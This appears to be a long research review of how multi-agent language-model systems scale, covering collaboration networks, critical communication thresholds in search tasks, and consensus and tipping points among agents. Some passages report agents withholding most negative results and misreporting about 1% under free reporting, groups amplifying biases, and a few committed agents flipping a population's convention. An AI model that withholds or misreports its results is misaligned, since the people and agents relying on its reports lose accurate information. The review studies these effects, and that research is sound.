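*ANet Patu-1* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, July 2026) reports that a varied group of cheap agents overtakes a group of identical agents built on a far stronger model once the varied group has about 2.6 members. The task was to design a protocol for collaboration between agents. Yuan and colleagues scored each design from 0 to 1 on six features, such as whether groups form on their own and whether decisions avoid a central bottleneck.

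Designs from the strong model, GPT-5.6, scored around 0.54, with no trend as group size changed. A single GPT-4o-mini agent scored 0.30. The score rose with more GPT-4o-mini agents, each told to reason from a different discipline, and reached 1.0 with six.

The crossover point in that paper is where the cheap group's rising curve meets the strong model's flat one, and neither group changes its behaviour there. Its position depends on the height of the flat line. If the cheap group's curve is a straight line from 0.30 for one agent to 1.0 for six, it passes the strong model's 0.54 at 2.7 agents. The strong model's designs ranged from 0.40 to 0.66, which would put the crossover anywhere from 1.7 to 3.6 agents.

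The rise was largely built into the experiment, because Yuan and colleagues list which scored features each discipline should bring out. The distributed-systems agent, for example, covers the stopping rule and the number of rounds, so adding it adds points for those features. The strong model received no such instructions, so the comparison changed both the model and the variety of the prompts. The score also measures the design on paper, not whether agents that use it complete more tasks.

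Mixing different models may still help. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests on difficult exam questions, a debating group of any size could provide at most as many independent answers as about 1.2 independent agents. Mixing three families of models raised that limit to 1.9, a real but small improvement for a group of up to 30.

### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of MacNet's sweep from 1 to 64 nodes with a model from 2025 or 2026. *Cognitive Cells*, published in August 2026, still cites the original result for logistic scaling and calls the evidence on scale mixed.

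Huang and colleagues did reimplement MacNet and checked its outputs against the original code. They ran it with two stronger models on ten benchmarks.

| Model | Single answer | Single agent, step-by-step reasoning | MacNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 61.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.1% | 62.6% | 59.5% |

MacNet's advantage over a single agent that reasons step by step disappeared with both models. These averages don't show how quality changes with network size, so they don't test the logistic law, but they suggest that the gain depended on GPT-3.5 or on the original benchmarks and grading.

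*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested agent systems of four sizes on command-line tasks. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy improved at each increase in size, while with the weaker GPT-5-nano it stayed nearly flat. Moving from a single agent to one of the larger systems raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 15.2%, but by only 3.0% when the results were weighted by tests, so most of the apparent gain depended on the choice of metric.

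In *MECoBench* (2026), one to five agents worked together in simulated physical environments on a fixed budget of steps. Performance generally rose, levelled off and then fell as agents were added. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested networks of 20 to 100 agents on problems such as electing a leader, and success fell smoothly to near zero as the networks grew. The problems grew too, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents. Zhan and colleagues' software experiment, with 1,024 agents, comes closest to MacNet in size, and its gains were gradual.

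Bertalanič and Fortuna challenge logistic growth more directly. They measured how many independent answers a group effectively provides, using the correction for shared errors described earlier, but let the correlation between agents change with group size. They fitted their formula to groups of two, three and five agents, and it predicted the values for seven to 30 agents with an average error of 5.5%, compared with 73.4% for a logistic curve. The comparison does not refute MacNet's law, because three data points are too few to fit a logistic curve reliably and the study measured the variety of answers, not their quality.

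### An experiment that would settle the point

Researchers would need to repeat the sweep with one current model and more network sizes, including every number of nodes from 1 to 12 to reveal any slow start. They would test both chains and meshes, and record the number of agents, links and tokens at each size. They would plot each benchmark separately, under both an all-or-nothing metric and a continuous one. They would also compare each network with two alternatives that use the same number of tokens. In one, a single agent would revise its own work, and in the other, a checker would pick the best of several separate attempts.

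The experiment would have to be large. Suppose going from 1 to 64 nodes raises the score by ten points. With K = 16, the first three added nodes would contribute 1.9 of those points if β is 1 and 0.6 if β is 2. To tell these values of β apart reliably, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.3 points, which takes roughly 28,000 graded answers at each size. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about four points.

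MacNet's claim would survive if, over some range, each added agent improved performance more than the last, as measured by a continuous metric and plotted on a linear axis, while the single agent with the same token budget showed no such acceleration. The steepening test would also require repeating the sweep on software projects with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 interdependent parts to see whether β keeps growing with project size.

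## Does communication between agents have a critical level?

MacNet's denser networks had more agents and more computation as well as more links, so they can't show whether communication itself has a critical level. In search tasks, researchers can isolate communication by fixing the number of agents and the number of guesses they check, and changing only how many other agents learn each result. Zheng and colleagues did this in September 2026, in the most direct test so far of whether success at a task has a threshold in connectivity.

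### Searchers that exchange hints

Huberman and Hogg, who predicted thresholds in 1987, also worked on an early version of this problem. With Scott Clearwater, they published "Cooperative Solution of Constraint Satisfaction Problems" in *Science* in 1991. Simple programs tried to solve puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and the sum must be correct. The programs posted hints on a shared board, and each hint was a set of digits that made one column add up. The study suggested a superlinear speedup, in which doubling the number of programs more than halves the time.

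Fontanari (2017) rebuilt the model in *Reputation blackboard systems* and did not find this. Sharing hints made the search about ten times as fast, but doubling the number of searchers only halved the time, as it does when they work separately. The puzzle has 3.6 million possible solutions and 351 possible hints, six of which are correct. Even a lone searcher filled the board in the first 4% of an average search. After that, there were no new hints to post, so the searchers in effect worked alone.

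In another version, searchers favoured hints from those whose current solutions were nearly right. A single searcher used the fewest steps in total. A hundred searchers used about 12 times as many, so they finished only about nine times as fast. Fontanari concludes that the board served as a memory. A communicating group should therefore also be compared with a single agent that remembers all its own results.

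Sharing more information can slow a search. In *Agent-based models of collective intelligence* (Reia, Amado and Fontanari, 2018), ten searchers sharing a board with room for only ten hints needed about a tenth of the steps they needed with an unlimited board. On the small board, searchers had to overwrite old hints, and correct hints tended to survive because they are compatible with one another.

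### Four kinds of search

Whether communication has a critical level depends on what a failed guess reveals about the other guesses. Zheng and colleagues distinguish four types of task.

Two of them appeared in the introduction. Guessing a password is a *needle* search, and following a trail of pointers is a *chain* search.

In a *hierarchical* search, each answer leads to narrower questions. A plumber looking for a leak finds the right floor, then the room, then the pipe. A plumber who rules out one pipe in the kitchen learns nothing about the pipes in the bathroom, so a result helps only agents searching the same branch.

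In a *factorizable* search, the same parts recur in many combinations. Suppose several cooks are trying to work out which four spices are in a sauce. If one cook finds that the sauce contains no cumin, that rules out every recipe with cumin, including recipes the other cooks reached by a different route.

Needle and chain searches have no critical degree, because their wrong candidates don't multiply. A ten-step chain takes ten rounds with or without communication, so adding communication links can't help a group that has only nine. In hierarchical and factorizable searches, each partial answer branches into several more detailed ones, most of them wrong, and communication can determine whether the wrong answers multiply or die out.

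### Where the wrong candidates stop multiplying

Each round multiplies the number of wrong candidates by about b(1 − mq)^d. Each survivor branches into b new candidates. An agent receives m results from each of its d neighbours, and each result eliminates a wrong candidate with probability q, so the candidate survives one neighbour's results with probability 1 − mq.

The value of q changes as candidates become more detailed, so we write q_t for round t. A search of depth T, meaning that a complete answer has T parts, goes through T − 1 rounds of branching. Over the whole search, the number of wrong candidates changes by the product of the factors for each round, which is

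b^(T − 1) × e^(−sd), where s = −[ln(1 − mq_1) + … + ln(1 − mq_(T−1))].

The quantity s measures how much pruning each link contributes. The critical degree d_c is the number of links at which branching and pruning balance, so that the product equals one:

d_c = (T − 1) ln b / s.

With fewer links, there are more wrong candidates at the end than at the start. The formula leaves out the candidates that agents eliminate through their own checks, which is reasonable while wrong candidates far outnumber checks. It also assumes that agents choose their checks at random and independently.

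### How depth changes the critical degree

In a hierarchical search, a result helps only agents on the same branch. After t rounds there are b^t branches, so a neighbour's result is relevant with probability q_t = b^(−t). With two new candidates per round (b = 2), that is half the time in the first round and about once in 1,000 times in the tenth. Links do almost all their pruning in the early rounds, but the search keeps branching at the same rate. Deeper searches therefore need more links, roughly in proportion to their depth.

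In a factorizable search, a candidate in round t contains t *literals*, each a single claim such as "the sauce contains cumin". If the task has L possible literals, a randomly chosen one appears in the candidate with probability t/L, so q_t = t/L. More detailed candidates contain more parts that could be wrong, and each result eliminates more of them. When pruning is weak, the formula reduces to

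d_c ≈ 2L ln b / (mT),

so doubling the depth halves the number of links required. The table applies the full formula with b = 2, m = 1 and, for the factorizable task, 100 literals.

| Search depth | Critical degree, hierarchical | Critical degree, factorizable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 21.8 | 3.0 |

For example, in a group with ten links per agent, wrong candidates in the hierarchical task decline for three rounds and then multiply in every later round. In the factorizable task, they multiply for six rounds and decline from the seventh. A short trial would therefore make the group look better than it is at hierarchical search and worse than it is at factorizable search.

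### The aircraft-software case

In one test task, agents look for the combination of six input values that makes a module of aircraft collision-avoidance software fail. The module has 12 inputs, such as altitude and separation. Zheng and colleagues give the task 46 literals, a depth of six, two branches per candidate and one check per agent in each round. The simple formula gives a critical degree of 2 × 46 × 0.693 / 6 = 10.6, and the paper's value is 10.9.

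A second task is a toy puzzle with 16 literals and a depth of four. The gap is wider here, since the simple formula gives 5.5 and the paper gives 6.10. The paper doesn't show its calculation, but two corrections to the simple formula reproduce its figures for both tasks. First, the formula approximates the logarithms in a way that understates pruning. Restoring them lowers the critical degree to 10.2 for the aircraft task and 5.1 for the toy. Second, agents start with empty inboxes, according to an appendix, so links prune nothing in the first round. Dropping that round from s raises the figures to 10.9 and 6.10. This changes the toy's figure more because the first round is one of only three.

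Another appendix lists the possible values of the 12 inputs, for a total of 44 literals instead of 46. Using 44 would change the corrected critical degree to 10.4, which is too small a change to affect the comparison with the experiments.

### Rule-based agents and language models

The third task is to discover an equation of motion by finding which four of 16 possible force terms it contains. All three tasks are factorizable, so the prediction that deeper hierarchical searches need more links remains untested.

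Zheng and colleagues first used simple programs that chose checks by fixed rules and reported every result. Across many versions of the tasks, the measured critical degree agreed closely with the theory, scoring 0.93 for the toy task, 0.97 for the aircraft task and 0.94 for the equation task, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the equation task, the measured values were on average 17% higher than the theory predicted. One possible reason is that an agent can lose all its candidates early and have nothing left to check, which leaves its neighbours with less evidence.

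They then tested four language models: two open-weight Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 Luna. Each group had 40 agents, and each agent started with eight candidates and had 0, 8, 16, 24 or 39 links. The researchers ran six versions of each task. For each number of links, they compared the number of wrong candidates before and after each round. They estimated the critical degree as the number of links at which the average growth in wrong candidates is zero.

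They also varied the rules of communication. Under automatic reporting, the system sent every true result to an agent's neighbours. Under free reporting, agents decided whom to tell and what to say, and they were allowed to lie. The table shows the estimates when agents were told to help the team.

| Agents | Toy, automatic | Toy, free | Aircraft, automatic | Aircraft, free | Equation, automatic | Equation, free |
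|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6.1 | – | 10.9 | – | 6.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

With automatic reporting, the number of links the models needed was within about 20% of the theory's prediction on the toy and aircraft tasks, but a third to four fifths above it on the equation task. The theory assumes that agents choose their checks at random. The researchers had hoped that capable models would choose better checks and need fewer links, but no model clearly did. Agents tended to extend their candidates with literals that an agent had already confirmed, which left earlier mistakes unchecked, and they often duplicated one another's checks.

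The estimates are indirect because nobody tested groups with one to seven links per agent. The critical degree of 6.6 comes from a straight line drawn between the results for zero and eight links. The theory does predict a straight line, since the logarithm of the growth factor falls by s for each link. But a sudden change at six links and a gradual one between zero and eight would look the same in these data.

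### Results that agents kept to themselves

Free reporting affected the Qwen models most. For Qwen3.5-9B, it more than doubled the critical degree on all three tasks. The models mostly left results out rather than misreporting them. They misreported about 1% of results or fewer, so false reports had little to do with the increase.

| Agents (free reporting, team instructions) | Positive results reported | Negative results reported |
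|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 84% |

Negative results are more useful than positive ones here because they eliminate wrong candidates, but Qwen3.5-9B withheld nearly two thirds of them. Across models and tasks, the critical degree under free reporting tended to increase more when agents reported a smaller share of their results (r = −0.91).

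The theory roughly predicts the size of the effect. If agents report a share f of the results that prune, each link is about f times as effective, and the critical degree rises to about d_c/f. For Qwen3.5-9B on the toy task, that gives 6.6/0.36, or about 18 links, against a measured 16. For Qwen3.5-4B it gives 12.7, against a measured 12.8. These checks are approximate because the reporting rates cover all three tasks together.

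Telling agents to maximise their own performance instead of the team's changed the estimates by less than 2.5 links in every case. For GPT-6 Luna, the estimates were slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Withholding therefore seems to be more a default behaviour of the models than a response to competition. It resembles what Yadav and colleagues found in their information-sharing game. A developer could remove much of it by making the software report every result. A group of 40 Qwen3.5-9B agents with 16 links each would then go from below the critical degree to above it on the aircraft task, without new links or a better model.

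### Why more reasoning raised the critical degree

Zheng and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna at five levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning raised the critical degree in most cases, meaning that agents needed more help from their neighbours, and made little difference in the rest.

With more reasoning, the agents had become too similar. Because they reasoned alike, they chose the same checks as the most informative, and a neighbour's message is worth little to an agent that has just made the same check. The average number of different literals that agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on the aircraft task and from 14.2 to 8.8 on the equation task.

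An appendix estimates how far such convergence can raise the critical degree. If all agents extend the same partial answer, a neighbour's result can eliminate only the newest part of a candidate, because everyone shares the rest. The critical degree then rises from about 2L ln b/(mT) to as much as L ln b/m. In the aircraft task, that is a rise from 10.6 to as much as 32 links, and in the toy task, from 5.5 to as much as 11. The Qwen models' critical degree exceeded 11 in the toy task under free reporting, so convergence alone can't explain their results.

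Reia and colleagues describe the same problem in much simpler searchers, which either changed their own solution or copied part of the best one in the group. A group of five that copied 96% of the time needed about a thirtieth as many steps as independent searchers. Large groups that copied often did far worse than independent searchers, because they kept returning to one attractive wrong solution by copying members that still had it. Removing links reduced this risk but also worsened the best performance the group could reach.

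Experiments with people have given similar results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reviews several and concludes that the same network can help or hinder, depending on how its members use what they learn from others. In one of them, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer found that people can do better when they communicate only now and then, because the breaks let them go back to exploring independently.

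More variety among the agents could in principle offset the convergence. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, widened the range of checks agents made. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 noticeably raised the critical degree for GPT-5.4 nano on the equation task but had fairly little effect elsewhere.

The reasoning experiment also shows that the critical degree is a limited measure of capability. As reasoning effort increased, individual agents were at least as likely to complete the search, and often more likely on the equation task. The critical degree rose too, although a higher critical degree normally means that a group needs more communication to succeed. This can happen because an agent that quickly finds the right answer has succeeded even if its neighbours' wrong candidates are still multiplying.

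### Does the critical degree mark a jump in success?

The experiments with language models measured the balance of wrong candidates. To get from there to success, Zheng and colleagues use an idealised formula in which the group picks one of its remaining candidates at random and exactly one is correct. If the group starts with A wrong candidates, its chance of success is

1 / (1 + A × b^(T − 1) × e^(−sd)).

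At the critical degree, the number of wrong candidates, A, is the same at the end as at the start, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + A). With forty agents and eight candidates each, A is about 300 and the chance is about 0.3%. In the aircraft task, where s is 0.318, the chance reaches 10% at 22 links, 50% at 29 and 90% at 36. The steep part of the curve therefore lies well above the critical degree of 10.9.

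Those percentages are pessimistic, because the formula leaves out the agents' own checks and a real search succeeds as soon as one agent finds and confirms the answer. Still, they show that the critical degree and the level at which success becomes likely can be far apart. An operator whose network has just passed 11 links per agent cannot conclude that it is about to solve the task.

The formula also implies that success doesn't rise more steeply in larger groups. Going from 10% to 90% success takes ln 81/s more links, or about 14 in the aircraft task, regardless of the number of agents. Doubling the group doubles A, so each success rate requires about two more links, but the curve doesn't get narrower. With group size as the measure of the system, the steepening test would therefore classify the change as a crossover.

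Depth has a different effect. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues measured success directly on the toy task with 80 agents and depths from three to eight. As depth increased, the rise in success occurred at fewer links, and its width shrank sharply relative to the number of links at which it occurred. They ran only eight searches at each number of links, so each measured success rate could change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points. The data clearly show the overall narrowing but are too coarse to determine its precise rate.

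The formula predicts a true phase transition if the number of literals grows in proportion to depth. Suppose a task always has four literals for every part of the answer, as the toy does. The critical degree then stays at five or six links, while the range over which success rises from 10% to 90% shrinks from about 12 links at depth four to about one at depth 40. The change becomes sharper as the problem grows, even if the number of agents stays the same. This supports part of the threshold view, since a small difference in communication could decide whether a group solves a very large problem, but it gives no reason to expect a jump merely because a network gains agents.

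A fully connected group is an exception, because each new agent gives every other agent another link. Such a group should pass the critical degree at eight agents in the toy task and at 12 in the aircraft task. Success would still rise as gradually as the formula for links implies.

### A sweep over both size and degree

Zheng and colleagues kept the group at 40 agents in their main experiments, so nobody has tested these predictions about size. Researchers could test them with groups of 40, 160 and 640 agents, and with every number of links per agent from 0 to 39 instead of only five values. They would hold the task, the model and the number of checks per agent fixed, and record the balance of wrong candidates and the share of searches that succeed. With eight runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 18 points. Reducing that to three points takes about 280 runs for each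 combination of group size and links per agent, which is practical with rule-based agents but expensive with language models.

If success rises over the same range of links per agent at every group size, the change is a crossover in communication, and tests on 40 agents are a fair guide to a network of 640 with the same number of links per agent. If the range narrows as the group grows, the theory is incomplete, and this would be the first direct evidence for the threshold view's claim of a phase transition in task success. The rise could also shift to more links per agent in larger groups, because more agents duplicate the same checks. A level of communication that worked in a small trial would then fail in a large deployment.

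The sweep should also test what happens when agents pass on results they receive. In the theory, results travel one link. If they travelled two, an agent with three links could learn from up to nine others, which is more than the critical degree of the toy task. With unlimited forwarding, results could reach every agent in a connected group, and the threshold would move towards one link per agent, the level at which random networks join up. But forwarding takes time and tokens, and language models that leave out many of their own results may not reliably pass on those of other agents.

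Finally, the comparison needs a single agent that makes all the group's checks itself and remembers the results. Because this agent doesn't divide the search, it would show how much of the benefit of extra links comes from recovering information that the group lost by dividing it. It would take much longer than 40 agents working at once, and some searches split the evidence among agents so that no single agent could get all of it. In the equation task, for example, each agent starts with a different short recording of the same physical system.

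## Are sudden shifts in group behaviour shifts in capability?

Groups of language-model agents sometimes change their behaviour abruptly, but the best-documented changes concern agreement. Researchers have studied whether agents settle on one option, which one, and what makes them abandon it. A change in agreement alters what a group can do only if the group's success at a task depends on agreeing.

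### Coupling and bias

Much of this research borrows the Ising model, in which each atom of a magnet points up or down, and replaces the atoms with agents that each choose between two options, A and B. *Coupling* is the pull of the other agents' choices, and *bias* is an agent's own tendency to choose one option whatever the others do. Random noise weakens both.

Let m be the share of agents that choose A minus the share that choose B. If every agent sees all the others, a large group settles where

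m = tanh(Jm + h).

Here J is the coupling and h is the bias, both measured relative to the noise, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Without bias, an even split (m = 0) always satisfies the equation. It is the only solution until J exceeds one, at which point it becomes unstable and the group drifts towards a majority for A or B. The table compares agents without bias to agents that would each choose A 55% of the time on their own (h = 0.1).

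| Coupling (J) | Size of the majority, no bias | Size of the majority, slight bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

Without bias, there is a true phase transition at coupling strength J = 1. Even a slight bias turns it into a smooth crossover. A strong bias makes agents agree even if they don't influence one another, so high agreement isn't evidence of strong coupling.

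### Conventions that form and flip

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one name by the 15th round. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, at about the same speed.

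The score in this game rises sharply over time within one group, not as the group grows. Two agents that choose among ten names at random lose 35 points per interaction on average, while agents that share a convention gain 100. Any of the ten names would work equally well as the convention.

Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. This bias came from how agents responded to their history. In one test, agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose between the letters Q and M. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents before they interacted would not have revealed this difference.

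Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the alternative name to a population that had already settled on a convention. Once there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. The share required varied with the model and the name. It was 2% in one case with Llama 3 70B (a single agent out of 48) and 67% in one case with Llama 2 70B. Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25%. For most models, the researchers counted only switches that happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time.

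This tipping point matters for security because someone who controls a few agents may be able to change the behaviour of many. It doesn't show a change in capability, since the population coordinates equally well before and after the switch. The researchers ran these tests with only 24 or 48 agents, so the results don't show whether the change gets steeper in larger populations.

### The group size at which unanimity fails

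A critical size for consensus would be more directly relevant to the growth of agent networks. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) report such a size for several models in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each group started evenly split between two meaningless labels, such as the letters k and z. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others and their current choices, then chose again. The researchers stopped each run after an average of ten updates per agent and checked whether everyone agreed.

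In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose the first label was close to

½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β is the *majority force*, which plays the role of the coupling J. For most models, the majority force weakened once groups became large enough. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes practically unattainable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Models with higher scores on the MMLU exam tended to have higher limits. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the limits for current models may be much higher.

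A short calculation shows what happens at the limit. When everyone else agrees, an agent chooses the other label with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one when

β > ½ ln N,

which is the condition that De Marzo and colleagues derive from the size of random fluctuations. For 80 agents, the critical majority force is 2.2. At that value about 79 of the 80 agents agree, and for Llama 3 70B at its limit the figure is about 29 of 30.

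The reported critical size is therefore the point at which groups lose unanimity, although nearly all their agents still agree. Full agreement is an all-or-nothing metric, and the share of agents in the majority changes much less at that size. But the time needed to reach full agreement grows with the logarithm of group size below the critical size and exponentially above it. The growth is exponential because all the dissenters have to join the majority at the same moment. A much more serious failure occurs when the majority force falls below one and no lasting majority forms, which happened with some models as their groups grew.

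The experiment can't show that the number of agents alone causes the decline, because every new agent also adds links and lengthens the list that each agent reads. The researchers found no major difference in performance between list lengths on simple counting tasks, so the models could apparently still read the longer lists. The populations of 200 in the naming game, whose agents met only in pairs, reached consensus without a similar slowdown, so the limit may depend on how much of the group each agent sees.

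### Larger groups with more predictable outcomes

Group size can also affect which option wins. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested four models in the naming game with 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "White" and "African". To simulate very large groups, they first measured how likely each model was to choose either word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions. The simulated agents could then look up these probabilities instead of calling the model each time.

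With GPT-4o, groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. The figure was 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. A few early matches can decide the outcome by chance in a small group, but these accidents average out in a large one, so a slight tendency in the model determines the result. Chance variation shrinks in the same way in majority voting.

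Flint and colleagues describe the group size at which one word always wins as a threshold. It ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With GPT-4o, however, the winning word's share of wins rises gradually towards 100% as the group grows, and the size at which the other word stops winning also depends on how many runs the researchers make.

Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one individual agents preferred. Llama 3.1 agents tended to choose "straight" over "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A safety test on one agent or a group of three could therefore mislead testers about what a larger group would do. Neither word was a better answer in this game, so the groups became more predictable without becoming more capable.

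### Agents that mostly follow their own bias

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* separates coupling from bias and finds that bias dominates. It placed copies of three small open models on square grids of 100 to 1,225 agents. Each agent saw whether its four neighbours had answered "yes" or "no", then chose which answer it would like to have. The paper fitted the agents' choices to the formula

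log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Jk),

where k is the number of neighbours that answered "yes" minus the number that answered "no".

Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest coupling. At the lowest sampling temperature, its coupling J was about 0.35 and its bias h towards "yes" was about 2.8, so an agent with four neighbours that all answered "no" would still answer "yes" 94% of the time. Without the bias, it would answer "yes" only 6% of the time. Phi-4-mini had almost no coupling, so the paper describes its resemblance to a critical magnet as coincidental. Mistral 7B agents agreed almost completely at every temperature, mainly because they shared a strong preference for "yes".

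Agreement declined through smooth crossovers as the temperature rose. The paper concludes that a consensus among such agents is little more than one agent's opinion repeated many times. If so, adding agents increases the apparent support for an answer without making the answer more likely to be right.

This result doesn't refute the majority force that De Marzo and colleagues measured, because the choice of words could explain much of the difference. They found that models preferred "yes" to "no" so strongly that swapping the labels at random did not remove the effect, whereas arbitrary letters caused only a slight bias. They also tested larger models and showed each agent the whole group. *Collective Alignment* itself reports that changing the prompt can greatly alter the balance between coupling and bias, so whether a group has a phase transition may depend on the wording of the question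 as well as on the model.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

The same equation can show how agreement affects accuracy when one of the two options is correct. Suppose agents working alone answer a benchmark's easy questions correctly 60% of the time and its misleading questions correctly 40% of the time. The bias favours the right answer on the easy questions and the wrong answer on the misleading ones. The table shows the share of agents in a large group that are right after influencing one another.

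| Coupling (J) | Easy questions | Misleading questions | Average, equal numbers of each | Average, three quarters easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 32% | 50% | 59% |
| 1 | 87% | 13% | 50% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 4% | 50% | 73% |

With equal numbers of each kind of question, the group goes from weak to nearly complete agreement while its average accuracy stays at 50%. When most questions are easy, accuracy rises, but smoothly, because the bias removes the phase transition.

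Coupling can do better than this if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Suppose each agent with the right answer has as much influence as 1.5 agents with the wrong one. In a group of 100, 40 agents with the right answer would then balance the 60 with the wrong one, so the right answer can prevail from a starting share of just over 40%.

There is evidence that sudden shifts in group behaviour can be shifts in capability. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 9,600 communities, normally of 32 agents, which exchanged messages for eight rounds. The simulations used four AI models, 40 competition mathematics problems with two possible answers each, and 20 political statements. On the mathematics problems, discussion improved accuracy on average, and wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong. In the mathematical model that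 the paper fitted to these discussions, agents with the correct answer had the most influence.

When groups discussed political statements, they often moved to the right, although the statements had no correct answer. Influence among agents can therefore spread a shared tendency as well as a sound argument. Some of the gain in mathematics may also come from agents reconsidering the problem, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments.

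El and colleagues estimate that coupling in their communities was already above the critical value needed to produce majorities. They did not compare accuracy above and below that value, so their experiment links discussion to accuracy but can't show whether accuracy jumps when coupling crosses it.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) comes closer to making that comparison. Ten agents running GPT-4.1 Nano debated which stocks to buy. In another task, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two AI-written answers was better. Each debate lasted seven rounds, and Okawa varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.5. At low temperatures, the agents quickly reached a biased consensus. The investment groups bought too many American stocks, and the judges favoured answers that their own model had written. Performance also fell, both in investment returns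 relative to the world market and in agreement with human judges.

Both bias and performance changed sharply over a narrow range of temperatures, and stronger agreement went with worse results. Okawa interprets the change as a crossover, which the theory predicts would become a phase transition in very large groups. But temperature also affects how each agent answers on its own, so the change in performance may not come entirely from the consensus. Investment returns are also a poor measure of skill here, since a portfolio full of American stocks does well or badly depending on the period. Mixing different kinds of agents made the transition more gradual, much as varied agents reduce shared errors in a vote.

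*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release about De Marzo and colleagues' work, mentions a follow-up study in which whole groups agreed on wrong decisions even though the agents behaved well individually. An abrupt consensus can therefore leave a group worse at a task than its members are alone.

### When a joint task needs agreement

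Losing agreement can still limit what a group can do. Agents that write separate parts of a program must use the same data format, and agents that move a heavy object must push in the same direction. Suppose each agent independently uses the wrong format 1% of the time, regardless of group size. The chance that every agent uses the right one is 90% in a group of ten, 37% in a group of 100 and 0.004% in a group of 1,000.

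If a single incompatible part ruins the program, groups of several hundred agents will almost always fail, even when 99% of their parts fit together. If other agents can convert the incompatible parts, the loss is small at every group size. The effect of losing unanimity therefore depends on how many dissenters the task can tolerate, just as the effect of a failed hand-off depends on whether another agent can repair it.

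A group also rarely has to reach agreement spontaneously. An operator can specify the format in the agents' instructions, a coordinator can choose it, or the agents can hold one binding vote. De Marzo and colleagues point out that human societies use institutions to organise groups too large for informal consensus. Zhan and colleagues' software groups kept improving up to 1,024 agents without a coordinator, but they ran a much newer model than any De Marzo and colleagues tested and may have been well below that model's limit.

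For some tasks, less agreement is better. Zheng and colleagues found that agents that converge on the same search paths duplicate one another's work. Discussion can also make a vote less reliable by making agents' mistakes more alike. A group working on such a task might improve when it becomes too large to reach consensus.

### Testing whether lost agreement lowers success

No published study seems to have increased the size of a group past its consensus limit while measuring success at a difficult task. Researchers could do this with software projects whose parts must share a data format. They would first measure the consensus limit for two models, then test groups smaller and larger than each limit. In one condition the agents would choose the format themselves, and in the other the operator would assign it.

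If losing agreement reduces capability, success should fall near the group size at which each model's agents stop agreeing when the agents choose the format, but not when the operator assigns it. If success falls at the same size in both conditions, the cause is something else, such as the extra work of coordinating more agents. The researchers should record the share of parts that fit together as well as the share of programs that work, because a program either works or fails, and that measure alone could make a gradual loss of agreement look sudden. About 100 runs at each size would be enough to detect a large drop.

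Researchers could also repeat the test, showing each agent the choices of only 20 others. If the limit then disappears, it came from the number of links or the length of the list, and a designer could avoid it without shrinking the group.

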